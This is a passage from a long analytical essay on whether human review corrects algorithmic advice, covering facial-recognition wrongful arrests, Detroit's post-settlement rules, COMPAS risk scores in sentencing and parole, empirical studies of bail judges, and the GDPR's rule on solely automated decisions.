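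Woodruff sued, and in August 2025 Judge Judith Levy ruled for Oliver, though she called the arrest "troubling for many reasons". A court that reviews a warrant looks only at what the officer wrote in the affidavit. To win, Woodruff had to show that Oliver had lied or had recklessly left out something material. Levy thought leaving out the tattoo might have been negligent, but negligence was not enough. The ACLU had argued in a brief that the search tainted the line-up, but Woodruff's lawyer expressly declined to adopt this argument, so Levy did not decide it. She added that Oliver would probably have had qualified immunity in any case. This doctrine protects officials from damages unless earlier law had clearly prohibited what they did, and nobody had cited an earlier case on facial recognition. The city had left the lawsuit by agreement in 2024. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Woodruff's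 lawyer planned to appeal and that Detroit had offered to settle before the ruling.

### What a pick from a line-up proves

Most of the people who approved the warrant were relying on Walker's pick. In an ordinary line-up, police suspect someone for a reason unrelated to looks, for example because his phone was near the scene. If the witness then picks him out, the resemblance is new information. After a facial recognition search, the suspect is in the line-up because he resembles the culprit, so a witness who picks him is largely repeating what the software already found.

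Suppose that 20 of every 100 suspects placed in line-ups are guilty, and that witnesses pick a guilty suspect 60% of the time. Suppose also that they pick an innocent suspect 10% of the time in an ordinary line-up, but 50% of the time if police chose him because he resembles the culprit.

| | Ordinary line-up | Line-up after a search |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty suspects picked (of 20) | 12 | 12 |
| Innocent suspects picked (of 80) | 8 | 40 |
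| Probability that a picked suspect is guilty | 60% | 23% |

In general, the odds of guilt after a pick are the odds before it multiplied by

P(pick if guilty) / P(pick if innocent)

This ratio is 6 in the ordinary line-up and 1.2 after a search. If the probability of guilt is 20% beforehand, a pick from an ordinary line-up raises it to 60%, while a pick after a search raises it only to about 23%. A witness's confidence does not solve the problem, because a witness can confidently pick a close look-alike. When Oliver asked Walker whether he was sure, Walker said yes.

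The 50% is an assumption, and the real figure would depend on how close the resemblance is and who else is in the line-up. If witnesses picked innocent look-alikes as often as guilty suspects, a pick would be no evidence of guilt. Evidence unrelated to appearance doesn't have this weakness. After a facial recognition search, phone records that were six times as likely to turn up if the suspect was guilty as if she was innocent would still raise the probability of guilt from 20% to 60%, because her face has no effect on where her phone was.

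Yu and Wessler, two lawyers at the ACLU, count at least seven wrongful arrests that followed tainted line-ups. Some of the line-ups had other defects too. In the case of Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested in January 2020, the woman who picked his photo had seen the crime only on video. Garvie also describes a New York investigation of a sock theft in which detectives texted a witness a single photo and asked whether this was the man.

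### Kimberlee Williams, Robert Dillon and Alvi Choudhury

Police do not always use a line-up. In Kimberlee Williams's case, a detective compared the photos herself, and the reference to facial recognition disappeared from the file. The ACLU (2026), which represents Williams, described the case in an April letter to the police of Anne Arundel County, Maryland. An unknown woman had withdrawn thousands of dollars from other people's accounts at bank branches in three Maryland counties. According to Yu and Wessler, a bank investigator sent her picture to Crimedex, an email list of police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran it through facial recognition software and sent back Williams's name.

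The investigator told police in the first county that facial recognition software had suggested Williams. Ten days later, he wrote to the other two counties only that "the impostor was recognized as Kimberlee Williams". Detective Kristine Mays of Anne Arundel County copied these words into her police report and her application for charges. A magistrate who read them could not have known that they referred to a software search run by an unidentified person. Garvie argues that facial recognition has been largely shielded from scrutiny in court for over 20 years because it is treated as only a lead. Officers often leave the search out of warrant applications, so judges and defendants may never learn of it.

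Mays compared Williams's old arrest photos with the bank's stills and noted earlier arrests for bad cheques. The police records showed addresses in Oklahoma and Ohio and no connection with Maryland, where Williams had never been. Her Facebook posts placed her in Oklahoma at the time. One fraudulent cheque was made out to a name that police do not appear to have looked into. On 20 April 2020 a detective in another county emailed Mays and others to say that he was unsure how the bank had identified Williams and wanted a separate verification. Mays had submitted the application twelve days earlier, but the police still had fourteen months before the arrest to check the identification.

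Williams spent six months in jail from June 2021, until prosecutors in all three counties had dropped the charges. The cases never went to trial, so no criminal court ruled on who was at fault. The ACLU blames Mays and her department, which had no policy on facial recognition at the time. It cannot blame a vendor because it does not know who ran the search or what software they used. This account comes from Williams's lawyers, but it quotes the memos and emails directly.

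Robert Dillon was arrested in Florida when police in Jacksonville Beach were looking for a man who had tried to lure a young girl at a McDonald's. According to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*, a search with grainy surveillance photos returned Dillon with a similarity score of 93%. A restaurant employee picked him from a line-up and told police he was a regular customer. Dillon lived more than 300 miles away and says he had never been to the town, and licence plate scans did not show his car near the restaurant. Prosecutors cleared him after he sent them text messages showing he had been at work all day. The employee's claim to know Dillon had made the identification seem stronger than Walker's, since people recognise familiar faces more reliably.

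Dillon is suing several agencies, as ABC News' *Man sues law enforcement* (2026) reported in June. One of them is the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs the database and gives 221 agencies access to it. The company Idemia supplies the algorithms. The sheriff's office replied that its results are never "matches" and that police must investigate independently, according to Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*. This is in effect the recommendation-only defence, and it leaves the fault with the police force that used the result.

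The College of Policing, which sets standards for forces in England and Wales, similarly tells officers to treat matches only as investigative leads. In *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested*, solicitor Iain Gould says that Thames Valley Police nonetheless asked for Choudhury's arrest based on a match with security footage of a burglar in Milton Keynes. Choudhury lived over 100 miles away in Southampton and had no convictions. His photo was in the police database because of an earlier wrongful arrest, and it was more than four years old. Officers compared the two pictures when they reviewed the match, but Gould believes they noticed only that both men looked Asian.

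Hampshire Police held Choudhury for almost ten hours. When officers came to interview him, they quickly agreed that he was not the man in the picture, so the most effective check came after the arrest. Gould puts most of the blame on officers who treated a guess as a fact, but he also cites test results that the Home Office published in December 2025 for the national police database. The false positive rate was 5.3% for Asian men and 0% for white men. An officer comparing two photos cannot detect that difference in error rates. Choudhury is suing, and no court has yet decided who was at fault.

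### How many wrongful arrests are known

In September 2026 Garvie, by then at the Policing Project, said there were at least 16 known wrongful arrests after a facial recognition match, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*, which relays a Fox News report. Yu and Wessler had listed 14 in the United States in April 2026.

The counts differ slightly. Biometric Update called Dillon the fifteenth case, but he was already on the April list. That list omits Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police arrested for cheque fraud in 2024 after a search by a detective in Kentucky, and Jalil Richardson of North Carolina, whom the sheriff's office in Jacksonville sought over a stolen car. What should count is also debatable. The same sheriff's office arrested a supermarket manager because a sex offender had used the manager's Facebook photos on a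 dating app. The software correctly identified the man in the photos, but he was innocent.

None of these figures gives an error rate. Garvie estimated in 2023 that US police had used the technology in tens if not hundreds of thousands of cases. Sixteen is very few by comparison, but it includes only the cases that became public. Wessler says that police sometimes deliberately avoid making notes about their use of AI, and a defendant who pleads guilty may never find out that there was a search. Nijeer Parks, one of the men on the ACLU's list, considered pleading guilty because he feared a 20-year sentence. The cases do show that the same few failures keep recurring in different police forces.

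### The police reply

After Woodruff sued, Detroit's police chief, James White, told a press conference that the software had done what it was designed to do, and he blamed the lead detective, according to Biometric Update's *Detroit police change facial recognition procedure as falsely accused woman sues*. He said the line-up had included the image that the software had matched, which broke department policy and was like putting "a suspect's twin in a lineup".

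This reply deserves serious consideration, because the software is meant to return similar faces and it returned one. A case from North Dakota is better evidence that the officers' choices matter. Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee, became a suspect in a series of bank thefts when police ran a search using the photo on a fake identity card. Her complaint says that two neighbouring police departments, Fargo and West Fargo, saw the same match. West Fargo declined to seek charges because nothing corroborated it. A Fargo detective obtained a warrant, and Lipps was in custody from July to December 2025. If the complaint is accurate, the departments' responses differed because of police decisions, since both had the same output.

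But White's account of Woodruff's arrest does not fit the court record. The line-up did not use the photo from the search, and someone other than the lead detective had chosen the photo it did use. White also faulted the lead detective for not asking the witnesses about the pregnancy, but the court found no sign that the detective knew before the arrest that Woodruff was pregnant. So the line-up seems to have gone wrong even though nobody broke the rule that White cited. Any recent enough photo of a close look-alike can mislead a witness, even if it is not the one the software found.

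Some of the failure in Fargo was the police department's own. According to Origo's *Hat hónapig volt börtönben egy nagymama egy MI-alapú arcfelismerő tévedése miatt* (2026), the then police chief admitted that his officers had wrongly believed the software had also analysed the banks' security footage. It had analysed only the photo on the fake card, and he pointed out that the person pictured on such a card may not be the person who used it. Officers who don't know which picture was searched will struggle to judge the result. Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match* reports that Fargo had no written policy on facial recognition and did not train officers to use it. In its answer to Lipps's $10 million lawsuit, the city denies that the detective presented her as positively identified. It says that other agencies ran the searches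 and argues that any fault lies with Lipps or with parties it does not control. Clearview AI, whose software produced the match, says its platform is meant to provide leads.

The ACLU says that in most of the known cases, police had received the standard warning and made the arrest anyway. One such arrest could be blamed on a careless officer, but after a dozen or more, police chiefs can foresee that the warning will often fail, and it is harder to blame only the detective. The wording is partly at fault, because a detective told to do "further investigation" may honestly believe that a line-up is enough.

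Courts have begun to enforce the lead rule against officers who skip corroboration. In November 2026, federal judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss Osorio's suit against the detective. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), he held that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also refused the detective qualified immunity at this stage. Osorio must still prove that the detective relied only on the match. Together with Woodruff's case, the ruling creates an odd incentive, because a detective who also runs a tainted line-up may be safer from a lawsuit than one who relies on the match alone, even though such a line-up adds little evidence of guilt.

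In Reno, Nevada, a casino's facial recognition system matched Jason Killinger with a man the casino had banned, and a police officer arrested him. A prosecutor who could not confirm the match asked a detective to look into it. The detective compared the two men on video and saw that they were different people, but court records show that she was ordered not to write a report. Killinger's lawyers argue that the city is liable because it did not train its officers to understand what a match means. The casino has already settled with him.

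### Detroit after the 2024 settlement

Detroit is a useful test of whether written limits work because it has tried both weak and strong ones. Its first policy, from 2019, already allowed police to use a match only as a lead and restricted searches to violent crimes and home invasions. Police arrested Woodruff while that policy was in force.

The stronger rules came from Robert Williams's lawsuit. ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit* explains that he accused the detective of misleading a magistrate through omissions in the warrant application, and the city of having had no policy on facial recognition at the time. The parties settled in June 2024, without the city admitting liability. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024) includes the full text of the new rules, several of which correspond to failures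 in the earlier cases:

| Failure | Rule in the settlement |
|---|---|
| Police treated a line-up pick as confirmation of a match | A match plus a line-up pick is not enough for an arrest or a warrant request without other independent, reliable evidence |
| Police went straight from the match to a line-up | A supervisor must first ensure that independent evidence points to the suspect |
| A woman who had seen only a video picked Robert Williams | Only people who saw the culprit in person may view a line-up |
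| Oliver was in the room when Walker picked Woodruff | An officer who does not know which person is the suspect shows the photos one at a time |
| Warrant applications left out how the search was done | Officers must attach a report with the probe image, its defects and any edits |

Two senior officers must also approve any arrest or warrant request that follows a match. The stated penalty for breaking the facial recognition policy is dismissal. The settlement required the police to audit their cases from 2017 to 2023 and to notify prosecutors of arrests that were based on a match alone or on a match and a line-up.

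Searches then became rare. Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police* reports 136 searches in 2021, 100 in 2023, 28 in 2024 and 9 in 2025. Only one of the nine searches in 2025 produced a lead. A plausible explanation is that detectives found searches much less useful once they could no longer go from a search to a quick line-up to a warrant. If so, much of the earlier demand depended on a shortcut that the 2019 policy was supposed to rule out.

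The settlement probably explains only part of the fall. Searches had already dropped by about a quarter between 2021 and 2023, and the department tightened its rules in August 2023, after Woodruff sued. Three lawsuits and the bad publicity may also have discouraged detectives. Detroit can also use the Michigan State Police's facial recognition system, and it is unclear whether the count includes every search made there on its behalf.

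Fewer searches should mean fewer wrongful arrests, but the drop doesn't show whether officers have become better at rejecting false matches. In the formula for errors after review, the number of cases *n* has fallen by 91% since 2023, but the correction rate *c* is still unknown, and one lead in a year provides almost no data for estimating it. The figures also don't measure the drawbacks of the rules. Three of the nine searches in 2025 concerned murders, and some of the searches that detectives no longer request might have identified a killer. Victoria Camille, a member of the board that oversees the Detroit police, thinks the low numbers are a good thing and wants facial recognition kept as a last resort.

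Detroit's experience is still some evidence that written limits can help. A general warning failed there, but use fell steeply after the rules specified which evidence counts as independent and who has to check it. Indiana has since put a similar restriction on line-ups into state law. The court can enforce Detroit's settlement until June 2028, and the city has agreed not to weaken the rules for four years.

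## Risk scores before judges and parole boards

A judge has to give reasons for a sentence, and a higher court can review those reasons, so courts ought to be one of the better settings for the recommendation-only defence. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the best-known American ruling on risk scores at sentencing, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a judge to use a score whose workings are secret, largely because the score had not determined the outcome.

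Prosecutors said Eric Loomis drove the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied involvement and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge ordered a pre-sentence report, which describes an offender's background. It came with an assessment by COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), software which Northpointe (now equivant) developed. COMPAS uses a person's criminal file and interview answers to score their risk of misconduct before trial, reoffending in general and violent reoffending, each from one to ten. Loomis scored high on all three.

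Northpointe designed COMPAS to help corrections staff plan treatment and supervision. The pre-sentence report warned against using the scores to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe a sentence should be. The prosecutor nevertheless told the judge, Scott Horne, that the scores were factors in determining the sentence. Horne ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime and because Loomis's history, his record under supervision and the risk assessment suggested that he was "extremely high risk to re-offend". He imposed six years in prison and five years of supervision. The scores therefore played a larger role at the hearing than the report allowed.

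### Why the court allowed a secret score

Loomis argued that the score violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure. Northpointe keeps how it weights the factors a trade secret, so he could not check whether the information about him was accurate. He also argued that he had a right to an individual sentence, whereas COMPAS compares people with groups, and he objected that the software takes gender into account.

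The court replied that Loomis could see his scores, check the 21 questions and answers about his criminal record, and argue that other facts showed the scores were wrong. It accepted that COMPAS can identify high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk individual. A sentence that depended on the score might therefore be unlawful, but a judge could consider the score along with other factors. The court also thought that a tool that ignored gender would misclassify both men and women.

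The outcome then depended on how much the score had influenced Horne. At a later hearing he said he had used it to corroborate his own findings and would have imposed exactly the same sentence without it. The court concluded he had given it "little or no weight". Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the same sentence if Horne had never mentioned COMPAS.

Horne may well have been right about this, but the evidence is his own account, which he gave after Loomis had challenged the sentence. The risk scores were also weaker corroboration than they seem because, according to Northpointe's guide, they depend largely on criminal history. Loomis's answers included 12 earlier arrests and at least five returns to custody while on parole. Horne had already counted that history against him, so a high score computed from the same record gave him little new information.

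The court did restrict future use of the scores. Judges may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. They may use them to help judge whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision, as long as the score is not the determinative factor. These rules are hard to apply together because the alternative to supervision for someone in Loomis's position is prison, so a judge who uses a score to help rule out supervision is also using it to help decide on prison.

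Chief Justice Patience Roggensack agreed with the result but wanted a clearer limit on how judges use COMPAS. She wrote that they may "consider" it but may not "rely" on it, meaning depend on it. The distinction makes sense in principle, but a judge who relied on a score could write the same explanation as one who only considered it.

### What the warnings leave open

The court also required every pre-sentence report with a COMPAS assessment to warn judges that the weighting is secret, that the scores describe groups, and that researchers in some studies have questioned whether the software rates too many minority offenders as high risk. The warnings also had to state that nobody had yet validated COMPAS on Wisconsin's population, that such tools need constant monitoring, and that Northpointe did not develop COMPAS for sentencing.

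These warnings are all relevant, but none gives a judge guidance on how far to discount a score. The Harvard Law Review's comment on the case, *State v. Loomis* (2017), objects that the warnings do not indicate how strong the criticisms are and that judges are poorly placed to work this out themselves. Freeman's *Algorithmic Injustice* (2016) also criticises the court for offering only warning labels against over-reliance.

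Suppose a Wisconsin judge thinks there is a 40% chance that a defendant will reoffend, and then sees a high risk score. If the software rates 60% of future reoffenders and 30% of other people as high risk, the score should raise her estimate to 57%. If the figures for Wisconsin are 50% and 40%, it should raise her estimate only to 45%. After reading a warning that no Wisconsin study exists, she knows that the figures for her state are missing, but she still can't tell whether to raise her estimate by 17 percentage points or by 5.

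The warning about minority offenders is even harder to act on. ProPublica analyzed cases in Broward County, Florida, and found that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as higher risk far more often than white defendants. The court cited this analysis, which Northpointe disputed. A judge who believed ProPublica might want to lower the scores of Black defendants, but that would be adjusting sentences by race, which she may not do. If she leaves the scores alone, the warning has no effect.

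Justice Shirley Abrahamson's separate opinion suggests that the court itself could not have done the discounting. The judges repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS works and received few answers. Northpointe offered to file a brief on the software's history and accuracy, but the court refused it over her dissent. Abrahamson wanted trial judges to assess a tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. Their assessments would at least show an appeal court what they had understood, but they would need the information that the Supreme Court lacked.

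Other lawyers doubted that warnings would change much. In Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, the law professor Christopher Slobogin predicts that a high score will still make a minimum sentence much less likely, all else being equal. EPIC's *Wisconsin Supreme Court Upholds Use of Sentencing Algorithms, But Recognizes Risks* (2016) quotes another law professor, Danielle Citron, who says that people tend to rely on automated decisions even when they suspect a malfunction. Loomis's file gives some support to both, since it contained a warning about the proper use of the scores, yet they were still among the reasons for his prison sentence. The vendor, equivant, read the ruling more favourably. Its *Wisconsin vs. Loomis* presents the ruling as confirmation that judges can keep using COMPAS, and points out that the score did not determine the sentence.

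### Whether discretion can repair a poor score

The court expected judges to disregard scores that did not fit the other facts of a case. *Supervising Automated Decisions* (2023), a chapter in a book on automated banks and states, argues that this cannot work. If a tool predicts better than people and spreads its errors at least as fairly, people should not override it on a hunch. If it predicts worse, they should not use it until someone has improved it. Letting each judge correct the tool case by case does not help in either situation.

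A 1943 study described in the chapter supports the first half of this argument. The psychologist Theodore Sarbin compared two ways of predicting the grades of 162 college students. A formula based on school rank and an aptitude test did slightly better than counsellors who had also interviewed the students and seen many more test results. The counsellors gave school rank and the aptitude test too much weight and made no systematic use of the other information. Having more information about the individual, which is the third premise of the defence, did not make them better at predicting.

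But the dilemma leaves out the possibility that a judge and a tool could do better together than either would alone, even if the tool is no better than she is. She may have information that the tool lacks, and its scores may reflect patterns that she could not see. Whether they do better together is an empirical question.

The chapter also objects that the state should not impose a burden as heavy as prison on the basis of facts that a person could not have avoided by choosing differently. Some COMPAS assessments consider family background, school grades and friends. Better accuracy would not answer this objection, and if a factor should not count at all, giving the score a little less weight does not solve the problem either. The objection applies most strongly to the broader COMPAS assessment of an offender's needs, which Loomis did not challenge. It applies less to the risk scores, which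 are based mainly on criminal history, because that history largely reflects what a person has done.

The same chapter gives a medical example of an advisory tool being used for something other than its intended purpose, without any court ruling. Lynn Webster created the Opioid Risk Tool, a questionnaire with ten scored items, to help doctors see which patients needed closer observation. He says he did not intend it as a reason to refuse anyone opioids, but doctors have used high scores to deny or withdraw pain treatment, and some have stopped seeing the patients. One of the items, a history of sexual abuse before adolescence, raises the score only for women.

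### Glenn Rodriguez and the standing of those who know

According to the Wisconsin Supreme Court, a defendant who can check the answers behind a risk score has some protection against mistakes. *Epistemic Injustice and Data Science Technologies* (Symons and Alvarado, 2022) draws on the work of the legal scholar Rebecca Wexler to retell the case of Glenn Rodriguez, a New York prisoner who checked the answers behind his score. Rodriguez's record described him as a model of rehabilitation, but the parole board refused to release him and cited his COMPAS score. He compared his assessment with those of other prisoners and concluded that one answer was probably responsible. His supervisor, whose job included giving reasons for or against parole, agreed and wrote to the officials in charge of COMPAS to ask for a reassessment, but the score did not change.

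Symons and Alvarado acknowledge that nobody without access to the software can confirm how much that answer mattered. Rodriguez may have been wrong about it, but to find out he would have needed to change the answer and recalculate the score, or look at the weights, and he could do neither. A defendant who wants privileged evidence often has to convince a judge that it could be necessary to his case, and Rodriguez would have had to do this for evidence he had never seen.

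Symons and Alvarado regard this as epistemic injustice, which Scheel also sees in Germany's treatment of asylum seekers. The philosopher Miranda Fricker, who developed the idea, distinguishes two forms. In testimonial injustice, people believe someone less than they should because of that person's social position. In hermeneutical injustice, an unfair social arrangement leaves people unable to understand or describe a harm they have suffered. Fricker's example is sexual harassment before it had a name.

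On this view, Rodriguez suffered hermeneutical injustice because the software's secrecy kept him from understanding why the board had denied him parole. His supervisor, who knew him directly, suffered a testimonial harm because the prison system gave the score more credit. The parole board members lost standing too, since they could not question or explain the score they had based their decision on. Symons and Alvarado do not call this last harm unjust, because the board members took part voluntarily and did not have to live with the result.

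Their account differs from Scheel's findings at BAMF, where inconclusive clues strengthened the caseworker's position because the caseworker interpreted them and used them in questioning. A parole board that receives a number from a secret formula has much less to interpret. It keeps its power over the prisoner but is less able to explain how it uses that power. This weakens the recommendation-only defence, which requires a decision-maker who can assess the advice as well as reject it.

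Symons and Alvarado use an invented example to show when it is unjust to prefer a machine's judgement to a person's. A university dean has to decide whether to make an offer to keep an art historian. Analytics software reports that her departure would not affect the university's reputation, and the dean believes it over the head of her department. If the software is more reliable than the head, he should defer and nobody has wronged him. But if it relies on citation counts, which mean little in art history, the dean has overruled an expert in favour of software unsuited to the field, and the head can't point to the mistake because the method is secret.

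The charge of testimonial injustice depends on how good the score is, which secrecy also makes hard to establish. The charge of hermeneutical injustice seems to stretch Fricker's idea. Rodriguez had the concepts he needed, since he could explain that one wrong answer had probably raised his score. But he could not see the formula, and no official had a duty to run it again. That complaint is simpler, and it would stand even if COMPAS were very accurate on average.

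### How often judges depart from recommendations

Wisconsin's corrections department expected its staff to disagree with tools like COMPAS in about 10% of cases, but judges in Kentucky have set recommendations aside more often than not. A 2011 Kentucky law made risk assessment a mandatory part of bail decisions, and the recommendation for people with low or moderate scores was release without a money payment. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) used data on more than a million criminal cases to compare decisions before and after the law. Judges changed how they set bail, but the share of people released rose only a little, and over time the judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and crimes before trial also increased. This comparison cannot fully separate the effect of the scores from other changes in the same years.

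Virginia gives judges risk scores when they sentence people for certain felonies. Stevenson and Doleac found in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* that the scores led to longer sentences for people rated high risk and shorter ones for people rated low risk. But the study found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time. One reason was that they were lenient with young defendants, whom the tool rated as high risk because of their age.

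In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2021), Imai and colleagues report a randomised trial of 1,891 cases in Dane County, Wisconsin, a design that avoids the main weakness of before-and-after comparisons. The researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that scores the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or commit a new crime. Seeing it made little overall difference to the judge's bail decisions or to what defendants did afterwards. There were signs that it made decisions milder for women and stricter for men with high scores. The trial covered only one county, and with fewer than 2,000 cases it could have missed a modest effect.

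These results support the second premise of the defence, that the person who receives an output can reject it. The scores had little effect on decisions in Kentucky and Dane County, which is hard to explain if judges simply do what the software recommends. The results are also a problem for agencies that introduce a score to change decisions, because judges who are free to ignore it often will.

### How a recommendation changes the cost of a mistake

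Recommendations can affect decisions even when average compliance is low. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2023) also studies Kentucky, and separates the effect of advising release from the effect of predicting that a defendant is low risk, since the two usually occur together. It compares similar defendants whose judges did and did not receive a lenient recommendation. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 40%.

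Albright's explanation is that a recommendation to release protects a judge from blame. If she releases someone who then commits a violent crime, people will blame her publicly, but nobody finds out if she jails someone who would have caused no trouble. The recommendation reduces the blame for a bad release because she can reply that she followed the official advice. Albright infers this from the pattern of decisions, since nobody can observe a judge's fear of blame directly. If this is right, the same score can lead to different decisions depending on whether the state attaches advice to it.

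McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, turn this kind of incentive into a mathematical model. A judge has to release or jail a defendant. Let *j* be the harm of jailing someone who would have behaved well, *r* the harm of releasing someone who goes on to offend or misses court, and *p* the judge's estimate of the chance that this will happen. Releasing has an expected harm of p·r and jailing has one of (1 − p)·j, so she should release when

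p ≤ j / (j + r)

If a bad release is three times as harmful as an unnecessary detention, she should release anyone whose risk is 25% or less.

Now suppose that the software recommends jail, and that the judge will suffer an extra personal cost *d* if she releases the defendant anyway and it goes badly. She might face an audit or a hostile newspaper story. She then releases only when

p ≤ j / (j + r + d)

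With *j* = 1, *r* = 3 and *d* = 6, the limit drops from 25% to 10%. The recommendation may also have changed *p* by giving her useful information, but the drop in the limit is a separate effect. It makes her jail people she believes are safe enough to release, and would do so even if the recommendation had told her nothing new.

The model also answers the dilemma about good and bad tools. McLaughlin and Spiess use a simple example in which the judge sees one number between 0 and 1 and the software sees another. The numbers are independent, all values are equally likely, and the defendant offends if the two add up to at least 1. The software recommends jail when its number is above one half. With the same harms as before, the average harm per case is:

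| Who decides | Average harm |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 0.375 |
| Software alone, at its best threshold | 0.375 |
| Judge who weighs the recommendation correctly | 0.188 |
| Judge who never dares to overrule a recommendation to jail | 0.219 |

The software is no better than the judge, but she halves the harm by using it, because each has information the other lacks. Fear of blame then cancels some of the benefit, though most of it survives in this example. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in other settings a fearful judge does worse with a recommendation than without one. The danger is greatest when outcomes are hard to predict, because the risk of a blameworthy mistake is then high whatever she does, and following the software becomes the safest choice for her.

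They suggest two changes to the design. If judges are afraid to overrule advice to jail, the software should give that advice less often. It can also give no recommendation when it is unsure, so that the judge can use her own information without having to overrule advice. Both changes assume the designer knows roughly how afraid the judges are. They also mean that a designer who wants good decisions has to predict the judge's behaviour as well as the defendant's. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a vendor only supplies information.

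The power to reject an algorithm's output is a matter of degree, because a judge who is legally free to overrule a score may still face consequences for doing so. An agency can discourage overrides by investigating every one that goes wrong, or weaken that deterrent by also investigating mistakes that came from following the score.

### Whether overrides improve decisions

The defence assumes that a person who can reject an algorithm's output improves decisions by doing so. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang tested this in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), a study of bail judges who could override an algorithm. Nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released, so they developed statistical methods to estimate the judges' mistakes. The study found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides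 were no better than random. In terms of the formula for errors after review, these judges introduced more errors than they removed.

The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. They seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to react less to striking recent events. So some judges fit the description in the third premise. But a defendant cannot know whether his judge is one of them, and a rule that gives every judge the same discretion does not distinguish them from other judges.

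Overrides can also make outcomes less equal. In an earlier paper on Kentucky, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Albright found that judges were more likely to override the lenient recommendation for Black defendants with moderate scores than for similar white defendants. This looks like selective adherence, where people follow the same advice more for one group than for another, but it could also reflect facts about the cases that the data do not contain.

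Other evidence favours the judges. In *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?*, Ben-Michael and colleagues used the Dane County trial to compare the judge's decisions with those the risk tool would have made alone. Seeing the tool's advice did not make the judge significantly more accurate, but replacing the judge with the tool would have made decisions worse. This does not contradict Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, who studied other judges and another algorithm, but it does mean that their 90% figure can't be assumed to hold in every court.

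The Virginia judges' leniency towards young people would be a mistake if the only purpose of a sentence were to prevent reoffending, but courts have long treated youth as a reason to punish less, because young people seem less to blame. The Wisconsin Supreme Court also noted that COMPAS addresses risk and treatment, whereas a sentence serves other purposes too, such as retribution and deterrence. A judge whose override looks like an error to a statistician may therefore be weighing purposes that the score leaves out. This defence of overrides is much weaker at a bail hearing, where the main question is how the defendant will behave before trial.

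### When the advice is wrong

Field studies rarely show how people respond to a particular piece of wrong advice, because the researchers cannot tell which advice was wrong. Experimenters can insert the errors themselves. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases with diagnostic advice from a chatbot. All the doctors had taken a course on using AI. For one randomly chosen group, the advice on three of the cases contained deliberate errors.

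The doctors who received only sound advice scored 84.9% on average, and those who received the flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment the difference was 14 percentage points. The chatbot's errors therefore affected the doctors' answers considerably, even though the doctors were free to ignore it and had learned about its weaknesses. The trial was small and used written cases instead of patients. It also had no group without advice, so it does not establish that flawed advice is worse than none. Still, it is some evidence that training and formal authority are not enough to neutralise bad advice.

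People also make the opposite mistake of rejecting good advice, as the West Point experiment showed. Research reviews suggest that such mistakes often cancel the benefit of combining human and algorithmic judgement. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, cite a review of 53 articles that measured people alone, algorithms alone and people with algorithms. The assisted people did best in only 16. A later meta-analysis found that combinations did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone, and that the losses were concentrated in decision tasks. These figures do not show that assistance usually does harm, because a combination can do worse than the better of the two and still do better than an unassisted person.

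McLaughlin and Spiess also report an online experiment in which participants made 25 hiring decisions about hypothetical applicants. Each participant used a randomly assigned version of the recommendation software. One version was designed on the assumption that people follow advice mainly when they are unsure, and it concentrated on those cases. Participants with this version made better decisions than either unassisted people or the best algorithm alone. They had no reason to fear an audit or a newspaper story if they ignored the software, whereas a bail judge might.

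## Credit scores and the European rule on automated decisions

In Eric Loomis's case, the main evidence of how much a risk score influenced his sentence was the judge's own account. When the EU's highest court considered a similar question about credit scores in 2023, it looked at how often banks followed them. It concluded that a company can make a decision about someone merely by supplying a score.

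### Article 22 and the word "solely"

The case concerned Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. The article gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One example in the GDPR's preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

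An organisation may still take such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and sets suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

The word "solely" seemed to give banks an easy way around the rule. A bank whose software refuses a loan needs an exception, but if an employee reads the score and signs the refusal, the bank can say that a person decided. Article 22 does not specify how much the employee has to do. Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities revised in 2018, a token gesture does not count, and the employee needs the authority and competence to change the decision. But an employee who has both can still miss most of the incorrect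 scores.

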